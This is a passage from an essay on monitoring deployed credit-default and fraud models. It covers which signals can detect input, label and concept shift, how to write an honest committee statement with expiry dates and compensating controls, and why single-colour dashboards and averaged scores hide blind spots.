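To fill in the fourth item, the team needs to know what each signal can detect. Solozobov's fraud study rates this for seven kinds of signal. The last column below corrects the ratings for the case in which outcomes change but the inputs do not:

| Signal | Change in P(X) | Change in P(Y given X) | Change in P(Y) | Change in P(Y given X) only, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
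| Scores | Strong | None | Weak | None |
| Features | Strong | None | None | None |
| Uncertainty | Moderate | Weak | Weak | None |
| Disagreement between models | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | None if all the models are frozen |
| Reviews, overrides, complaints | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate if people learn facts the model lacks |
| Early outcomes | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, for changes that show early |
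| Substitute labels | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | None for rules that use only the inputs, moderate for outside records |

The entry for disagreement needs the largest correction, because disagreement between frozen models depends only on the applications. Solozobov supports this correction by writing that no combination of unlabelled proxies can detect concept shift that changes neither the inputs nor the model's confidence.

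The companion credit study describes the blind spot of disagreement too narrowly, as the case where all the models degrade identically. If two models are frozen, one's error rate can double while the other's stays the same, and they will still disagree about exactly the same applicants as before. A bank relying on the study's description could therefore wrongly conclude that two models with different designs are enough. The "moderate" rating is fair when one model has learned from recent outcomes. The report should list disagreement with such a model as a separate signal, along with its label delay.

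The entry for feature monitoring under label shift is also too low, and "weak" would be a better rating than "none". When the share of defaulters changes, the mix of files changes with it, so feature monitoring has some chance of detecting the shift. In the earlier example, 77% of defaulters and 9% of good payers had recently missed a payment elsewhere. If the share of defaulters rises from 3% to 6%, the share of applicants with a missed payment rises from about 11% to 13%. With 1,000 applicants, a test would detect this rise about half the time.

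Solozobov also recommends that a bank use at least one signal from each part of the table, including the last four rows, which may be able to detect concept shift. But the practical minimum in the same study includes only the first three rows (scores, features and uncertainty). A bank that installs only this minimum has no signal for concept shift when the inputs are unchanged, and it should state this in its report.

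### A statement for the lender's committee

At the end of December 2026, a typical dashboard might tell the lender's committee:

"Model healthy. All indicators within limits. Last validated December 2026."

With the same data, the monitoring team could instead write:

| Item | Credit-card default model, 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claim | The team found no change in December's inputs or scores. It has not verified the model's accuracy for any card opened after 30 June 2025, about 18,000 cards. |
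| Signals | The score PSI was 0.006, compared with January to June 2025. Chance alone would rarely take it above 0.01. No feature test raised an alarm, but a rise of less than about four points in the share of applicants under 25 could have gone unnoticed. Of the 1,000 cards opened in June 2026, 10 are in default, as the model predicted. |
| Assumptions | Applicants with a given file still default as often as they did in early 2025. Defaults still build up at the usual pace. |
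| Failures that would not show | A moderate rise in defaults among people with the same files. Any rise that begins more than six months after a card is opened. Good applicants wrongly declined. |
| Last labelled check | Finished on 31 December 2026, for cards opened in June 2025. Of 1,000 borrowers, 50 defaulted, as predicted. The model had marked 30 of them. Declined applicants were not included. |
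| Compensating control | New customers get a limit of at most $1,000. The team compares early defaults with the predictions every month. Owner: the chief credit officer. |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or sooner if 18 or more of any month's 1,000 cards default within six months, or if the application form or a data supplier changes. On expiry, underwriters review every application until the committee renews the statement. |

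Either version could describe a model that works well or one that has begun to fail, but only the longer version makes that clear. "Not verified" means that the committee is taking a risk, not that accuracy has fallen. The table shows how large the team thinks the risk is and who is responsible for it.

The early defaults are the only item in the table that could reveal concept shift before the final labels arrive. If people with the same files became a third more likely to default, the lender would expect about 13 early defaults from a month's cards instead of 10, and the alarm at 18 would go off only about 13% of the time. The table therefore lists a moderate rise among the failures that would not show. If the default rate doubled, the alarm would go off about 70% of the time.

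The length of the unverified period depends on the model. In the hospital systems that Kopanitsa studied, sepsis labels arrived within two weeks, so a statement about a sepsis model could list only the last two weeks as unverified. For a language model whose answers experts can check by reading them, the lag could be a few days. With a shorter lag, the statement keeps the same form, but the compensating controls can be lighter.

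### No alarm, no monitor and old evidence

An empty alarm log can mean several things, and they call for different responses:

| State | What has happened | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | The monitor checked enough recent cases and found nothing | Continue, with the stated controls |
| Monitor not working | The software failed, data did not arrive, or there were too few cases | Repair it, and treat the period as unobserved |
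| Evidence out of date | The monitor works, but the last labelled check is older than the committee allows | Obtain new labels or restrict the model |

The lender could have a working monitor, no alarms and a labelled check that is too old, all at the same time, so the report needs a separate entry for each.

US airport weather reports make a similar distinction. If an automatic station's lightning sensor is out of order, the station adds the code TSNO, which means no thunderstorm information is available. Without the code, a pilot might think the sensor was working and had detected no thunderstorms.

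Solozobov's framework has a separate status, "monitoring-impaired", for when part of the score has no available signal. The software then keeps using the last valid reading so that a short interruption does not reduce the whole score to zero. This is sensible for an hour or a day, but over a month, a reading taken before a fault could hide the fault. The display should therefore show the age of each reading, and the software should discard readings that are too old.

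Missing readings can also be evidence of failure, because a broken feed can both stop the monitor and corrupt the model's inputs. Suppose 5% of months have a broken feed, and the monitor goes down in 30% of those months but in only 2% of the others. In a month when the monitor goes down, the chance of a broken feed is 0.015 ÷ (0.015 + 0.019), or about 44%. An engineer should check the model's inputs before restarting the monitor.

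The team can test the monitor with a known fault to check that a lack of alarms doesn't just mean the monitor is broken. Once a week it could copy the latest applications, triple the income in each copy, and run the copies through the monitor without making lending decisions from them. If no alarm goes off, the monitor isn't working. This tests only whether the monitor detects input faults, so the report should not present it as a test for concept shift.

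### How one colour hides a blind spot

Many dashboards combine all their indicators into a single green, amber or red light. Suppose the lender's light is green while at least 80% of the indicators are quiet. Ten indicators use only the applications and scores, and an eleventh compares early defaults with the model's predictions. Borrowers start to default more often, and the eleventh indicator raises an alarm. The other ten, 91% of the total, stay quiet, so the light stays green. Only the eleventh indicator can detect this problem, and each new input indicator the lender adds further reduces that indicator's influence on the light.

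If the lender turned the light red whenever any indicator raised an alarm, a healthy model would show red in 43% of months, assuming 11 independent indicators, each with a 5% false-alarm rate. The light would still miss concept shift until the early-default indicator had some data.

Weighted averages have the same weakness. In Solozobov's fraud test, estimated reliability combined scores (weight 0.25) and uncertainty (weight 0.5). The study recommends later adding disagreement between models (weight 1.0), which would then make up 57% of the estimate. If two frozen models agreed on 95% of payments in the last window of the scenario in which only the labels changed, giving a reading of 0.95, estimated reliability would rise from 0.64 to 0.82 and the sufficiency score from 0.294 to 0.330, although the model's actual F1 had fallen to 0.008. The committee would become more confident because of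 a monitor that doesn't measure fraud.

Averaging also hides disagreement between signals. If one reading is 0.9 and another is 0.3, the average of 0.6 looks like mild deterioration everywhere. When signals disagree, Solozobov advises banks not to assume that either is right, and to increase manual review or quickly obtain labels for some recent decisions. The committee can follow that advice only if it sees both readings.

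A better display has one line for each type of failure:

| Type of failure | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Broken data feed | No alarm, and the monitor detected the weekly test fault |
| New kinds of applicants | No alarm |
| More defaults among people with the same files | Not verified for cards opened after June 2025, early defaults as expected |
| Good applicants wrongly declined | Never checked |

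A committee member can read this nearly as fast as a coloured light. Showing the bottom line as green would mean claiming something the lender has no evidence for.

### Whether readers take in stated limits

Busy readers may skip caveats, or caveats may make them lose trust in the whole report. Experiments give some reason for optimism about trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers noticed when a figure came with uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers.

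Readers also interpret the same words differently. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which uses phrases such as "very likely" for defined ranges of probability. The volunteers took the phrases to mean probabilities much closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the range beside the phrase helped. Reports to a committee should therefore give figures and dates, such as "18,000 cards" and "30 June 2025", instead of phrases like "some recent decisions".

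Telling people how uncertain a forecast is can also improve their decisions. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) asked students to decide whether to salt roads on cold nights. Those who saw the probability of frost made better decisions than those who saw only a forecast temperature, and they trusted the forecast more.

If a monitoring report leaves out what the monitoring cannot see, readers may assume that the team has ruled out any failure the report doesn't mention. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found a similar mistake in a game where one player knew a number and could reveal it or keep quiet. Players mostly kept quiet about low numbers, yet the players guessing the number guessed too high when it wasn't revealed.

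The participants in these experiments were students and members of the public judging news, weather and numbers in a game, not risk committees reading about a model's blind spots, so the results are only suggestive for the lender. The lender could run its own inexpensive test. For example, it could randomly give each of 60 managers either the "model healthy" message or the full statement, then ask whether the report would probably have shown a one-third rise in defaults among people with the same files. The right answer is no. If most readers of the full statement still answer yes, the team should rewrite it.

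Habit is a harder problem than trust, because readers will probably come to ignore a caveat repeated word for word every month, as they would an alarm that goes off every month. The expiry date gives some protection, because the committee has to vote on it and the model loses its automatic approvals if it doesn't.

### Adversaries, excuses and the demand for one answer

Disclosing that the monitoring has blind spots tells fraudsters little, since researchers have published this and fraudsters already try to look like ordinary customers. Details such as the alarm thresholds, the features being monitored and the groups that auditors rarely sample would help them more. Bankers who worry about this can give those details to the committee and the bank's supervisor and keep them out of widely circulated documents. Disclosing random audits does little harm, because a fraudster who learns that the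 bank checks one payment in 50 still doesn't know which one.

Keeping these gaps secret within the bank would do more harm, because the people who could pay for a compensating control would not know they needed one. The fraud team should also tell them that monitoring can miss attacks on the labels. Solozobov describes poisoning, in which attackers corrupt the data a model learns from. When labels arrive late, the bank may retrain its model on corrupted data before anyone notices. A labelled check that uses the same corrupted labels would not reveal this.

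A more serious worry is that stating a limit becomes an excuse for not addressing it. Experimental evidence for this comes from *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. One explanation is that the advisers felt they had given fair warning. A monitoring team that has written "accuracy not verified" might likewise feel less need to verify it.

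Safety cases have failed in a related way. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the loss. Many of the people who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork.

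Disclosure is not enough by itself. The US agencies' advice on using a model before validation combines a warning with controls. The lender's statement does the same by naming an owner and an expiry date. An internal auditor could count how often the committee renews a statement without any new labels. Three such renewals in a row would suggest that the caveat has become a formality.

Finally, a committee has to make a single decision about whether to keep the model, but it can do so without a verdict on the model's health. Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction. An auditor gives a single opinion on a company's accounts. If the accounts are badly wrong, the opinion is adverse. If the auditor could not get enough evidence to judge, and the gap could matter a great deal, the auditor issues a disclaimer of opinion. Investors take both seriously and understand that they mean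 different things.

Solozobov similarly argues that a committee monitoring a model can have enough evidence to intervene but too little to know what has gone wrong. It is also common to have too little evidence to call a model accurate but enough to keep using it within limits. On 31 December 2026, the lender's committee can decide to keep the model, cap new customers' limits at $1,000, and vote again by 31 March.
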